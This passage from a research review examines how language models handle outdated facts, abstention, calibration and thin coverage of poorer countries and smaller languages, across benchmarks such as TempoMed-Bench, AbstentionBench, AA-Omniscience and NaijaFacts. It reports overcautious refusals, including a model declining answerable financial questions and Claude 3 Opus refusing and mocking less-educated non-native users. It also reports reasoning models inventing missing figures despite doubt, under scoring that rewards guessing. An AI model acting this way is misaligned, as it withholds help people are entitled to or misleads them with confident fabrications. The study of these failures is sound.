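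Qian and colleagues tried a partial substitute, using eleven small models whose developers had trained them only on text up to a known year between 2014 and 2022. These models should be able to answer questions about facts from before that year but not after it. Their accuracy was between 25% and 30% for both periods, so they had learned too little to reveal a boundary. The test needs a larger model with a strict cutoff and, preferably, searchable training data.

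Finally, a result applies only to the version and settings tested. Qian and colleagues reached the large models through an intermediary service, asked each question once, and excluded one model because they couldn't confirm its version. Jia ran the same Qwen model at three levels of numerical precision, a setting that companies change to save computing power. Adding a date shifted its predictions by 19 points at 8-bit precision and 17 at 4-bit, but only 6 at 16-bit, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The measured cutoff moved by no more than a month.

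A boundary may therefore remain valid when a model's other behaviour changes, but a test of the model's claims may not. Jia keeps the old results and adds a new entry whenever a model's settings change, recording the precision, the reasoning settings and whether search was off. Developers should do the same for claims of knowledge after each round of post-training and each change to the system prompt, because one sentence about the date removed nearly all of GPT-5's claims of knowledge.

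## AbstentionBench and TempoMed-Bench: whether models decline or give outdated answers

In FinDendro, researchers ask a model whether it knows a fact, but most users just ask for the fact. The model then either declines or answers, and its answer may be outdated if the fact has changed since the model learned it. In *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) used their benchmark, TempoMed-Bench, to count how often each of these happens with medical guidelines that professional societies have revised.

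### Questions about revised guidelines

Guan and colleagues started with about 23,000 papers from PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical articles. A language model picked out the guidelines and linked each to earlier versions by the same society on the same topic. It then looked for recommendations that had changed for the same patients and the same decision, and another model checked the results. This process found 721 changes, and a model wrote a multiple-choice question about each.

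One question concerns a change in how the Korean Society for the Study of Obesity diagnoses obesity. In 2022, the society used body mass index (BMI) alone, with a threshold of 25. In 2024, it began to require a second sign of excess fat, such as a large waist, and to look for related illness at any BMI. The question describes a woman with a BMI of 24.2, a large waist, diabetes and a fatty liver, and asks for her diagnosis under the 2024 guideline. Of the five options, one follows that guideline (she has clinical obesity), one follows the 2022 version (she doesn't), two are distractors that match neither, and the last is "I do not know the answer".

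Each model answered every question three times, with the options rearranged or relabelled. Guan and colleagues don't define the "invalid" category, which presumably covers replies that their scoring program couldn't match to an option.

| Model | Up-to-date | Outdated | Distractor | Invalid | Unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 70.7% | 15.1% | 2.9% | 8.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.1% | 16.9% | 3.1% | 9.0% | 0% |
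| GPT-4o | 45.0% | 7.6% | 1.7% | 9.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion parameters | 46.3% | 15.9% | 6.2% | 0% | 31.6% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 53.6% | 27.1% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 3.6% |

GPT-4o gave half as many outdated answers as GPT-5, but only by declining more than a third of the questions. For each outdated answer it avoided, it also gave 3.4 fewer up-to-date answers than GPT-5. When it chose a medical option, it was right 83% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5, so abstaining made its answers only slightly more reliable. However, GPT-4o is an older model and may know less than GPT-5, in which case many of its refusals replaced answers it would have got wrong.

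The up-to-date column probably overstates the models' knowledge. A Llama model with only three billion parameters is unlikely to have memorized the current version of half of these guidelines. The wording of the options may help models choose correctly. In one example, about safety checklists for radiotherapy, the up-to-date option is also the longest and most thorough, with automatic alerts, a formal risk analysis and routine updates. A model could pick it because it sounds like good practice.

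In another experiment, Guan and colleagues changed the year in each question to that of the older guideline, which made the older recommendation the right answer. The models' accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of what it had been. Guan and colleagues suggest that training makes models forget older guidance, but a model that ignored the year and chose the best-sounding option would show the same drop. Such a model would also keep choosing correctly for guidelines published after its cutoff, which may be part of why accuracy declined gradually for newer guidelines, with no sudden fall at the reported cutoff.

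The models were also poor at identifying when a recommendation changed. Guan and colleagues showed them an old and a new recommendation and asked, for every year from 2000 to 2026, whether the guideline then in force supported each one. GPT-5 switched from the old to the new at about the right year in only 3.6% of cases. This is a harsh test, because a few stray answers out of 54 can spoil the pattern. Still, the result weakens the case for having a model date its facts instead of mentioning its cutoff, since a model that can't tell which years a recommendation applied to can't reliably say "this was the advice in 2022".

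Search helped less than one might expect. Without it, GPT-5 correctly answered 79.7% of the questions about the newer guidelines in this part of the study. (The scores without search are higher here than in the table, possibly because of the invalid answers.) Adding ToolUniverse, a collection of biomedical search tools, raised this to 85.3%, but Biomni, a biomedical research agent, lowered it to 76.6%. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% without search and changed by about a point with either. The largest gain was on questions about the older guidelines, where ToolUniverse raised GPT-5's score from 37.7% to 51.9%.

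In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the system found the correct guideline but still answered wrongly, which they attribute to conflicting material from a general web search. These questions should also be easier to search for than most because each names the society and the year, which patients asking about a treatment usually leave out.

### A question that contains no date

The year in a TempoMed-Bench question is also a hint that timing matters. Pęzik and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B no such hint when they asked it about lead in factory workers' blood, and it relied on older US limits without a caveat. They warn that a model with a search tool can fail the same way, because it may not identify the question as time-sensitive.

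Models can be much more careful when the subject is obviously news. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash both refused 99% of Pęzik and colleagues' questions about events after each model's last changepoint. Grok 3 refused 58%, and the smallest Gemma 3 model tested refused 13%. Even the 99% rates are weak evidence of how these models would handle the lead question, which they might not connect with their cutoffs.

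The lead example is a single anecdote, and the date is only part of the problem. The newer limit comes from the EU and doesn't bind an employer in Ohio, so a good answer would also say which country's rules it used. A model could give both the date and the country without detecting any uncertainty of its own. Committees revise legal limits, drug doses and treatment guidelines. When an answer depends on one of these, the model could routinely name the standard and its date, even if the user doesn't mention a year, as in "Under the US workplace rules I know of, which may have changed since 2023, ...".

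### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta (2025) tested abstention on a wider range of questions. They combined 20 datasets into a set of over 35,000 questions that a model shouldn't answer directly, and tested 20 models on them. Some questions have no known answer or depend on opinion. Others rest on a false premise ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?") or leave out something essential, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. One of the six categories, "stale", covers facts that may have changed since the training data ended.

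Many of the stale questions come from FreshQA, a public question set that its maintainers keep up to date. Kirichenko and colleagues compared the answers in its October and December 2024 versions, and the model was supposed to abstain if an answer had changed and respond otherwise. But a model whose training data end before October can't know which answers changed by December. It can at most add a caveat to the kinds of fact that change often, and this scoring will count some of those caveats as mistakes.

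AbstentionBench also defines abstention broadly. If a model names Ana Ruiz as mayor of Port Ellery and adds that its information ends in January 2026, AbstentionBench counts this as abstaining, whereas TempoMed-Bench always counts choosing the old answer as outdated. A vague disclaimer would probably pass as well. If so, a model that added one to every answer would have perfect recall (the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains) but lower precision (the share of its abstentions that were appropriate). Kirichenko and colleagues measured both but focus on recall, because most models rarely abstained when they should have answered.

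AbstentionBench's main finding concerns reasoning training, which teaches a model to work through a problem in writing before it answers. The paper compares two models with versions of them that were trained further in this way.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Recall on unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| The same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 81% | 46% |
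| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| The same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 80% | 43% |

Both models became more accurate and much worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues describe the drop in abstention as 24% on average, which in these figures means 24 percentage points, or about a third of the original recall. Making a model larger had almost no effect. Llama 3.1 had a recall of 68% with 405 billion parameters and 66% with 8 billion.

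AbstentionBench examines the drop in abstention most closely on mathematics, using word problems with everything but the final question deleted. The reasoning models often made up the missing numbers and solved the resulting problem. Their written reasoning expressed more uncertainty, but their final answers left it out. Letting s1.1 reason for longer made it more accurate but no better at abstaining, and worse at it on some datasets. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly finds that reasoning models internally distinguish solvable problems from unsolvable ones but often fail to abstain.

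Kirichenko and colleagues suspect the reward is at fault, because this kind of training usually gives it only for correct final answers. Their evidence is fairly weak. They tested the Tülu 3 models, whose developers released a copy after each stage of post-training. The stage that rewards checkable answers lowered recall from 53% to 51% in the small model and from 67% to 66% in the large one. DeepSeek's model lost 20 points, though it learned by imitating a larger reasoning model. Examples in which every problem has a solution may teach a model to expect one, even without a reward.

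Reasoning doesn't always have this effect. OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, had a recall of 66%, close to GPT-4o's 69%. A system prompt that described when not to answer raised recall for both kinds of model without much loss of precision. Kirichenko and colleagues consider this a patch that doesn't fix the models' poor reasoning about uncertainty. They may be right, but users have little reason to care whether a sensible "I don't know" comes from a system prompt or from better reasoning.

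The results show that better reasoning doesn't automatically improve abstention. But these models all date from 2024 or early 2025, so the results don't establish how often a current assistant makes this mistake.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general explanation that applies to models with and without reasoning training. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. The model gave three different dates, all wrong.

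Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pre-training. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one that it hasn't learned. They prove that, after pre-training alone, a calibrated model's error rate on such facts will be at least about the share of them that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should make up at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives. That share matters because it is a standard estimate of how much the model hasn't seen at all. The result suggests that models will make more errors where coverage is thin, because most facts there appear rarely. But post-training could teach an assistant to say "I don't know" instead of guessing.

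Kalai and colleagues argue that tests discourage models from admitting uncertainty. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore earns 0.1 points on average, while abstaining earns zero. A model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure, so developers who want high scores will end up with a model that guesses. Of ten popular benchmarks they checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit. Search doesn't remove the incentive, because guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search fails to settle the question.

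Their remedy is to take points away for wrong answers and to say so in the instructions. The test states a confidence threshold t, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is:

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper gives a penalty of 2 for this threshold, which doesn't match its own formula.)

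| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Without a penalty, answering always beats the zero points for abstaining. With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% sure should decline.

Applying the same rule to TempoMed-Bench shows how much the choice of penalty matters. With no penalty, GPT-5 gets 71 points per 100 questions and GPT-4o gets 45, counting outdated and distractor answers as wrong and invalid ones as zero. With a penalty of 3, the two models tie at 17 points. With a penalty of 9, which corresponds to a threshold of 90%, GPT-5 falls to −91 and GPT-4o to −38. So GPT-4o is the better model only for someone who thinks a wrong answer does more than three times as much harm as a right one does good. That's a reasonable view of medical advice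 and an odd one for a pub quiz. (The models didn't know about any penalty, and might have answered differently if they had.)

The argument about incentives is convincing, but Kalai and colleagues don't test it by training one model under each scoring rule. Research on rewards for calibration comes closer. A penalty also works only if the model's confidence is well calibrated, which is a particular problem for outdated facts. Suppose a model has 95% confidence in who held an office at its cutoff, and this kind of office changes hands every four years on average. Six months later, the chance of a change is 12%, so the model's confidence should be about 0.95 × 0.88 = 84%. It should answer if the threshold is 75% and decline if it is 90%. A model that doesn't adjust for the six months will still have 95% confidence and answer in both cases. For a software version that lasts three months on average,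 the right figure after six months is only 13%, but the same model's confidence would still be 95%.

### How current models score when errors cost points

AA-Omniscience is a benchmark that penalises wrong answers and includes current models. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original version, which has 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software. The models have no search tool, and the prompt tells them that admitting they don't know is better than a wrong answer. The score is:

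score = 100 · (right − wrong) / all questions

A model therefore loses one point for each wrong answer, which corresponds to a threshold of 50%. It loses nothing for declining or for a partly correct answer. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the benchmark, also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all questions that the model didn't get fully right.

When the benchmark appeared in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero. GPT-5 at a high reasoning setting tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but had a hallucination rate of 81%. Claude Opus 4.1 got fewer questions right but had the best score because it declined more often.

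The best scores are now far higher. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the version from October 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The new version leaves out questions that had become too easy, so the improvement is larger than the difference in scores. The next table shows the shares of right and wrong answers, calculated from the published figures, and the score each model would get with a penalty of 3.

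| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Score, penalty of 1 | Score, penalty of 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 (2025 version) | 39% | 49% | 12% | −10 | −109 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (2025 version) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 5 | −58 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy of any model, but it gave a wrong answer rather than declining on about 69% of the questions it didn't get right, not much better than GPT-5 a year earlier. It makes fewer errors mainly because it answers more questions correctly. Gemini 4 Carbon's share of right answers is nine percentage points lower than Fable's, and its share of wrong answers is about 17 points lower, a much better trade-off than GPT-4o's on the medical questions. Fable is the better choice only for a user who thinks a wrong answer does at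 most about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

These scores measure how models handle obscure knowledge. They are weak evidence about outdated answers, since fewer than 2% of the original questions concern information that first appeared in 2025. A model could score very well and still miss that a guideline has changed.

### Right answers withheld

A model can have a low hallucination rate without being useful. In earlier results from Artificial Analysis, MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model, had the lowest rate, at 1%. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero. Jackson and colleagues point out that it would also have scored zero overall, which would have ranked it fourth out of 36 models at launch. Even the most cautious model they tested declined only 58% of the questions. They suggest that a later version of the benchmark could deduct half a point for a wrong answer,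 which would favour models that answer more.

However, changing the penalty doesn't reveal how many right answers a model withholds. Gemini 4 Carbon declined or only partly answered about 37% of the questions, and the published results don't show how many of those it could have got right. Finding out would take a second run in which the model has to answer every question. Li and colleagues did this with GPT-6 Astra, which declined nearly all of their financial questions but got about half right when it had to choose. Developers could publish both the share of questions answered wrongly and the share of right answers withheld, so that a hospital and a quiz app could each pick a suitable model.

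They would need to do so for more than one kind of question. GPT-6 Astra led that earlier set of AA-Omniscience results with a score of 44, so it must have answered at least 44% of the questions correctly. The same model answered many questions in one test and almost none in another, perhaps because of the subject or the wording of the prompt. Both AA-Omniscience and AbstentionBench are entirely in English, so they can't show whether a model that declines sensibly in English does the same in a language with far less training text.

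## WorldBench and multilingual abstention: countries and languages with thin data

A model can do well on a standard factual test and still know little about much of the world. *Whose Facts Count?* (2026) found that only 8.4% of SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual questions, concerns the Global South. A model could get all of those questions wrong and still score above 90%.

Nor can a model detect such gaps by comparing two dates, as it can with a recent event.

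### The same questions about every country

In *WorldBench*, an early measurement, Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024) asked 20 models from 2023, including GPT-4 and Gemini, the same questions about nearly every country. The questions covered eleven statistics that the World Bank publishes, including population, unemployment, maternal deaths and women's share of seats in parliament. Each statistic had data for about 200 countries, which gave 2,225 questions in total. The prompt showed a worked example about Switzerland and told the model to reply with a number only. The correct answer was the average of the World Bank's figures for the past three years.

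They measured the error of each answer as:

error = |a − b| / max(a, b)

Here a is the model's number and b is the World Bank's. The error is 0 when they match and approaches 1 as they move apart. If a country has 400 maternal deaths per 100,000 births, answers of 200 and 800 both have an error of 0.5.

| Countries | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
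| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

The error for sub-Saharan Africa was about 1.5 times that for North America. The 15 countries with the lowest errors were all high-income, and the 15 with the highest were all low-income. Every model did noticeably worse on some regions than on others.

The formula may account for part of the gap between regions, because missing by the same amount produces a larger error when the true value is small. If a country emits 0.1 tonnes of CO2 per person and the model's answer is 0.2, the error is 0.5. If a country emits 15 tonnes and the answer is also off by 0.1, the error is about 0.007. CO2 emissions had one of the largest gaps between regions. But so did the share of energy from renewable sources, which tends to be higher in poor countries, so small numbers can't be the whole explanation.

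In 650 replies, the model mentioned the World Bank, often as if citing it. The average error in those replies was 0.465, no better than usual, so the mention was not a reliable sign that the model had looked the figure up. Actual searching did help. Giving a Cohere model web access cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02.

Moayeri and colleagues excluded replies without a usable number, including refusals. The errors they report therefore measure how wrong the models were when they answered, not how often they declined.

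### Whether current models have closed the gap

*NaijaFacts* (Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, separating the effect of the country from that of the language. Native speakers of four Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions about population and health statistics, such as the fertility rate. The researchers asked each question about Nigeria, the UK and the US, in English and in all four languages. The table gives the average accuracy of eight models in English and in Yorùbá, the language in which they did worst.

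| Country asked about | In English | In Yorùbá |
| --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 50% | 27% |
| United Kingdom | 49% | 28% |
| Nigeria | 20% | 11% |

In English, the models' accuracy was about 30 percentage points lower on questions about Nigeria than on questions about the UK or US. Switching from English to Yorùbá lowered accuracy by 9 points on Nigerian facts and by more than 20 on British and American ones, where it started higher. Letting the models reply in English to questions in the Nigerian languages changed their accuracy by less than two points, so trouble writing those languages didn't cause the drop.

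Some of the gap could be due to the models' training cutoffs. Of the 100 Nigerian questions, 81 draw on a 2024 health survey whose final report appeared in 2025, which may have been too late for some of the models. Afolabi and colleagues reply that the models did no better on questions about the 2006 census, but only three questions draw on it. Claude Opus 5 provides better evidence that cutoffs aren't the whole explanation, because its training data run to May 2026 and it still got only 28% of the Nigerian questions right in English.

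The three strongest models (GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6) scored 28% or 29% on Nigeria in English, while the other five averaged 15%, so better models do know more about Nigeria. But the same three scored 66% to 79% on the UK and US, a gap of at least 37 points, which is wider than the average gap across all eight models. Models have apparently improved faster on statistics about rich countries.

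The gap depends on the kind of fact. Afolabi and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 5 about all 54 African countries, in English. It answered 98% of the questions about politics correctly and 96% of those about culture, but only 26% of those about official statistics. These questions have no British or American counterpart for comparison, and models struggle with numbers about other places too. In an earlier test of knowledge about US counties, which the paper cites, accuracy was 57% on narrative questions and under 16% on numerical ones.

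Other recent studies mostly agree on the direction of the gap but not on its size:

- *TiEBe* (2025) has over 23,000 questions about notable events in 23 regions. Models' accuracy tended to rise with a country's GDP, human development and years of schooling.
- In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, models did worst on Africa and Asia, whatever their size or developer. North America supplies 78% of the questions, so the overall score hides this.
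- All the models in *MultiGlobeQA* (2026), a test of geographical reasoning, did better on high-income regions, but only by 1.0 to 5.8 points.
- *Around the World in 24 Hours* (2025) found no Western advantage on questions about time and place. Llama 3 70B did best on those involving African countries.

None of these studies repeats WorldBench's questions on current models, and they score answers differently. If the true fertility rate is 4.8 and a model answers 4.6, NaijaFacts marks the answer wrong, while WorldBench would record a relative error of 0.04. Still, the evidence suggests that the best models can now correctly state the prominent facts about most countries, but that a large gap remains for official statistics.

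Search won't necessarily close the gap between high-income and low-income regions. When *MultiGlobeQA* supplied the models with the relevant facts, the advantage of high-income regions grew to between 4.4 and 9.0 points. It also had about twice as many facts to supply for those regions, so a model that reads the right source may still find less in it about a poor country.

### Whether confidence falls as much as accuracy

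*Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reports that when a question is asked in another language instead of English, models' confidence falls only about half as much as their accuracy. The researchers tested 25 open models that choose between options and give a probability for each. Each model answered the same questions in English and 13 other languages. Companies use such models to route requests or block harmful ones, usually by acting on any answer above a set confidence.

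| Language | Change in accuracy (points) | Change in confidence (points) | Accuracy above the English threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| German | −1.7 | −0.9 | 93.6% |
| Average of all 13 | −3.5 | −1.8 | 92.6% |

For the last column, Du and colleagues found the confidence above which 95% of a model's English answers were right, then applied the same threshold to the other languages. In Tamil, 10% of the answers above the threshold were wrong, compared with 5% in English. On knowledge questions alone, accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 points and confidence by 3.3.

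The real losses are probably larger, because a language model translated about a fifth of the non-English questions, and those were easier than the human-translated ones. On a reading test in Tamil, accuracy was 15.3 points below English with the human translation and 6.2 points below with the model's.

Older and smaller models are less consistent. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, tested eight model families using expected calibration error, or ECE. This sorts answers into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

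ECE = Σ (n_g / N) · |accuracy_g − confidence_g|

N is the number of answers and n_g is the number in group g. Llama 3 had an ECE of 4.6% in English and an average of 23.1% in 14 other languages, where it was generally underconfident. Aya, a model built for many languages, was overconfident in all of these languages, including English.

A low ECE doesn't make a model's confidence useful for disclosure. In Yorùbá, Llama 3 had an ECE of only 8%, but it got just 27% of its answers right on a four-option test where guessing would get 25%. Zhou and colleagues also measured how often a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one when one of each is picked at random. For Llama 3, this was 80% in English and 58% in Yorùbá; chance would be 50%. Its confidence scores could have supported a general warning to Yorùbá speakers, but they would have been little help in identifying which answers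 to trust.

Assistants usually express confidence in words, and those words can mislead too. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), 11% of GPT-4o's confidently worded answers in English were wrong, compared with 18% in Mandarin, a language with plenty of training text. On *KoSimpleQA* (2025), a set of factual questions about Korea, models often stated confidence near 100% even when they were wrong.

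Post-training may be part of the cause. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training on example instructions made models more confident in low-resource languages without making them more accurate, even when those languages weren't in the examples.

Models that can't recall a rare fact tend to output something more common instead, and *Popular but Wrong* (2025) found that models are more confident in a wrong answer when it is better known. For example, a model asked for the mayor of a small town might confidently name the mayor of the nearest city. Average confidence in wrong answers fell from 77% to 25% after correcting for how well known the names were. A developer could therefore give a model some usable signal of where its coverage is thin, even if the model's own confidence doesn't provide one.

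There is less evidence on countries than on languages. Moayeri and colleagues asked each question five times to see whether a model's answers varied more for countries where its errors were larger. For most statistics, the correlation was only 0.3 to 0.4. It reached 0.75 for population and was about zero for economic output per worker. *Global AI Bias Audit for Technical Governance* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B declined more questions about sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia than about richer regions, which may show some ability to detect where its knowledge is thin. But the model gave a factual reply to only 11.4% of questions, and the study didn't check whether those replies were true.

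### Abstaining with feedback in related languages

In *Teaching LLMs to Abstain across Languages via Multilingual Feedback*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) tested whether methods for getting a model to abstain work outside English. Some methods did up to 20.5 percentage points worse in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. One of them asks the model how confident it is, and in low-resource languages Aya-13B gave the same number, such as 0.8, for almost every question.

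Their own method has three steps:

1. The model answers the question.
2. It reviews its answer three times, writing each review in a different language related to that of the question. By default, the researchers chose languages that were close in grammar, sound, geography and ancestry.
3. It reads the reviews and decides whether the answer is true. If it decides that the answer is false, it abstains.

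A model may have learned different facts in different languages, so reviews in several languages could expose an error that a review in one language would miss. Consistent with this, reviews in related languages contradicted each other more often than reviews in a single language, and the decision to abstain was most accurate when the reviews disagreed. In a separate comparison, choosing languages by shared culture instead of using the default raised the score for low-resource languages from 44% to 53%.

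"Abstain accuracy" is the share of questions on which the model either answered correctly or withheld a wrong answer. On encyclopedic questions in seven low-resource languages, GPT-4 scored 68% with the new method, up from 62% with the best earlier one. Feng and colleagues report this gain as a 9.2% improvement, which is relative. In high-resource languages, GPT-4 scored 79% with the new method, still about 11 points higher.

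High abstain accuracy, like a low hallucination rate, doesn't make a model useful. The encyclopedic questions have four options, so a model that guessed at random would be right 25% of the time. If it declined every question instead, its abstain accuracy would be 75%, higher than GPT-4's 68% in the low-resource languages.

The questions were machine-translated from English, and some of the largest gaps between languages were in subjects such as US history. The experiment therefore measures how well a model judges its knowledge of American history when asked in Tamil, which may differ greatly from how well it judges its knowledge of Tamil Nadu.

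The model also abstained inconsistently across languages. Feng and colleagues compared the questions it declined in three high-resource languages and found that it declined 70.5% of them in at least two. The figure was 48.4% for three low-resource languages. If two people ask the same question in different languages, one may get an answer and the other a refusal.

### Missing reading and missing evidence

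A model may know little about a group of people because little information about them exists, or because it learned little of what does exist. The Nigerian statistics are an example of the second problem. Every figure in NaijaFacts is public, but Afolabi and colleagues suspect that models learn few of them because they appear in tables in PDF reports, while training text is mostly prose. Models can also miss information because of the language it is written in. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025) compared models' English answers with Wikipedia and found that, for five of eight countries, the answers reflected the English pages more than those in the local language.

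Missing evidence is a gap in the research itself. If a drug's clinical trials enrolled few people from some group, nobody knows exactly how well the drug works for them, and training a model on more text wouldn't fill that gap.

Suppose a doctor in Ibadan, Nigeria, asks how often a new blood pressure drug causes facial swelling in Nigerian patients. (The drug and figures are invented.) In the main trial, 80 of 8,000 patients, or 1%, had swelling.

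In the first version of the example, Nigerian hospitals have since followed 5,000 patients and published the results in a PDF report, which the model never learned. A good answer would be:

"In the main trial, about 1% of patients had facial swelling. I know little about results from Nigeria, but hospitals or the medicines regulator there may have published some, so it's worth checking with them."

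In the second version, there was no such follow-up. The trial included 60 people from West Africa, none of whom had swelling. This sounds reassuring, but if the true risk is p, the chance of seeing no cases among n people is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, which for 60 people is also 5%. The risk in West Africa could be several times the average, and the trial might well have missed it. A good answer would be:

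"In the main trial, about 1% of the 8,000 patients had facial swelling. Only 60 patients were from West Africa. None of them had swelling, but 60 people are too few to rule out a risk as high as 5%. I don't know of a larger study, so I suggest asking patients to report any swelling."

Mixing up the two caveats would do harm. In the first version, telling the doctor that nobody has studied Nigerian patients would discourage the doctor from looking for research that exists. In the second, suggesting that local figures may be available would send the doctor looking for a report that nobody has written, when the useful advice is to watch patients more closely.

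A model can often recognise missing evidence more easily than gaps in its own reading, because trial reports usually list who took part. It can learn those details or look them up like any other fact, but to recognise gaps in its reading, it has to estimate how much it hasn't seen. If it can't tell which applies, it can say so: "I don't know of any figures for Nigerian patients, and I can't tell whether none exist or I just haven't seen them." A search may settle the question if it finds a report with the figures. An empty result is weaker evidence, because chatbots have failed to find existing news articles in Hindi.

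### Why coverage is harder to disclose than a date

A model's coverage of a region varies by topic, so no single number describes it. If Claude Opus 5 told users that it knew little about Africa, this would be accurate for fertility rates but not for presidents and capital cities.

The amount of text in a language is also a poor guide to how much accuracy models lose in it. Of the four Nigerian languages in NaijaFacts, Pidgin has the fewest Wikipedia articles, about 1,600, but the models lost the least accuracy in it, probably because it is close to English. Losses vary between models too. In Du and colleagues' tests in Tamil, models built on Qwen3.8 lost an average of 15.4 points, while those built on Gemma 4 lost 4.0.

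Developers rarely publish the make-up of their training data. Zhou and colleagues wanted to compare Llama 3's calibration in each language with the amount of training text, but Meta hasn't released that information, so they used each language's share of Common Crawl instead. For Qwen3, they reported that the data span 119 languages, which doesn't show how much text there is in each.

Models also don't reliably report which languages they support. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel*, Mukherjee, Meng and Anastasopoulos (2026) asked five models to list their supported languages, wording the request in 20 ways. Llama 4 Maverick listed anywhere from one language to 183. The researchers then had it write a sentence in each language it claimed and checked the sentences with a language detector. Only English passed every time. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each claimed 187 languages across the 20 requests,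 and some of those also failed the check.

The models weren't much better at declining tasks in languages they handled badly. Mukherjee and colleagues explicitly allowed refusals, but on tasks such as translation and writing code, the models usually attempted at least 94% of the requests and often got them wrong. Even a model that answers correctly may not say what it left out. When *GIScholarBench* (2026) asked models for future research directions in geographic information science, they listed eight to ten without indicating that the list might be incomplete, though it covered only a small part of what researchers went on to study.

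Test results by country and type of fact would be more useful to a developer than the amount of text, because test results can support simple rules. One such rule would have Claude Opus 5 add a caveat to every official statistic about an African country and to nothing else. The table shows this rule applied to the model's 6,689 answers about the 54 African countries.

| Rule | Answers with a caveat | Share of those that are wrong | Wrong answers without a caveat |
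| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caveat on everything about Africa | 6,689 | 60% | 0 |
| Caveat on statistics only | 5,358 | 74% | about 44 of 1,331 |

The second rule catches about 99% of the errors and doesn't affect the politics and culture answers. To follow it, the model only has to identify questions about statistics, which is much easier than detecting gaps in its own knowledge. The benefit in actual use would be smaller, since statistics presumably make up a smaller share of users' questions than of this test. If the assistant can search, it should use the same rule to decide when to look up a figure.

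### Whether caveats become worse service

If an assistant adds caveats or declines to answer wherever its data are thin, it will do so more often for people in poorer countries and speakers of smaller languages, who may have the fewest other sources. Du and colleagues' figures show that treating everyone identically doesn't solve this. The numbers of wrong answers below are calculated from their averages.

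| Policy, per 100 questions | Answered | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English, with a threshold set for 95% accuracy | 85 | about 4 |
| Tamil, with the English threshold | 80 | 8 |
| Tamil, with its own threshold for 95% accuracy | 60 | 3 |

With the same threshold, Tamil speakers get about twice as many wrong answers as English speakers. With a threshold that makes accepted answers equally reliable, they get 25 fewer answers. The stricter threshold removes 20 answers that the looser one allows, of which 15 are right and five are wrong. An assistant could give all 20 with a caveat, so that users get the right answers and are still warned about possible errors. A caveat therefore usually serves these users better than a refusal.

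Training for a particular language doesn't automatically fix this. *More Capable, Less Faithful* (2026) gave models solvable and unsolvable maths problems in English, French and Greek, and told them in the prompt that some might be unsolvable. Models adapted to French or Greek rejected more of the unsolvable problems in that language, but also more of the solvable ones.

A more serious worry is that the model will react to who is asking. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, gave three models multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with and without a short biography of the user. Claude 3 Opus refused 3.6% of the questions without a biography, and almost 11% with one describing a non-native English speaker with little education. Some of its refusals to less educated users mocked their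 English.

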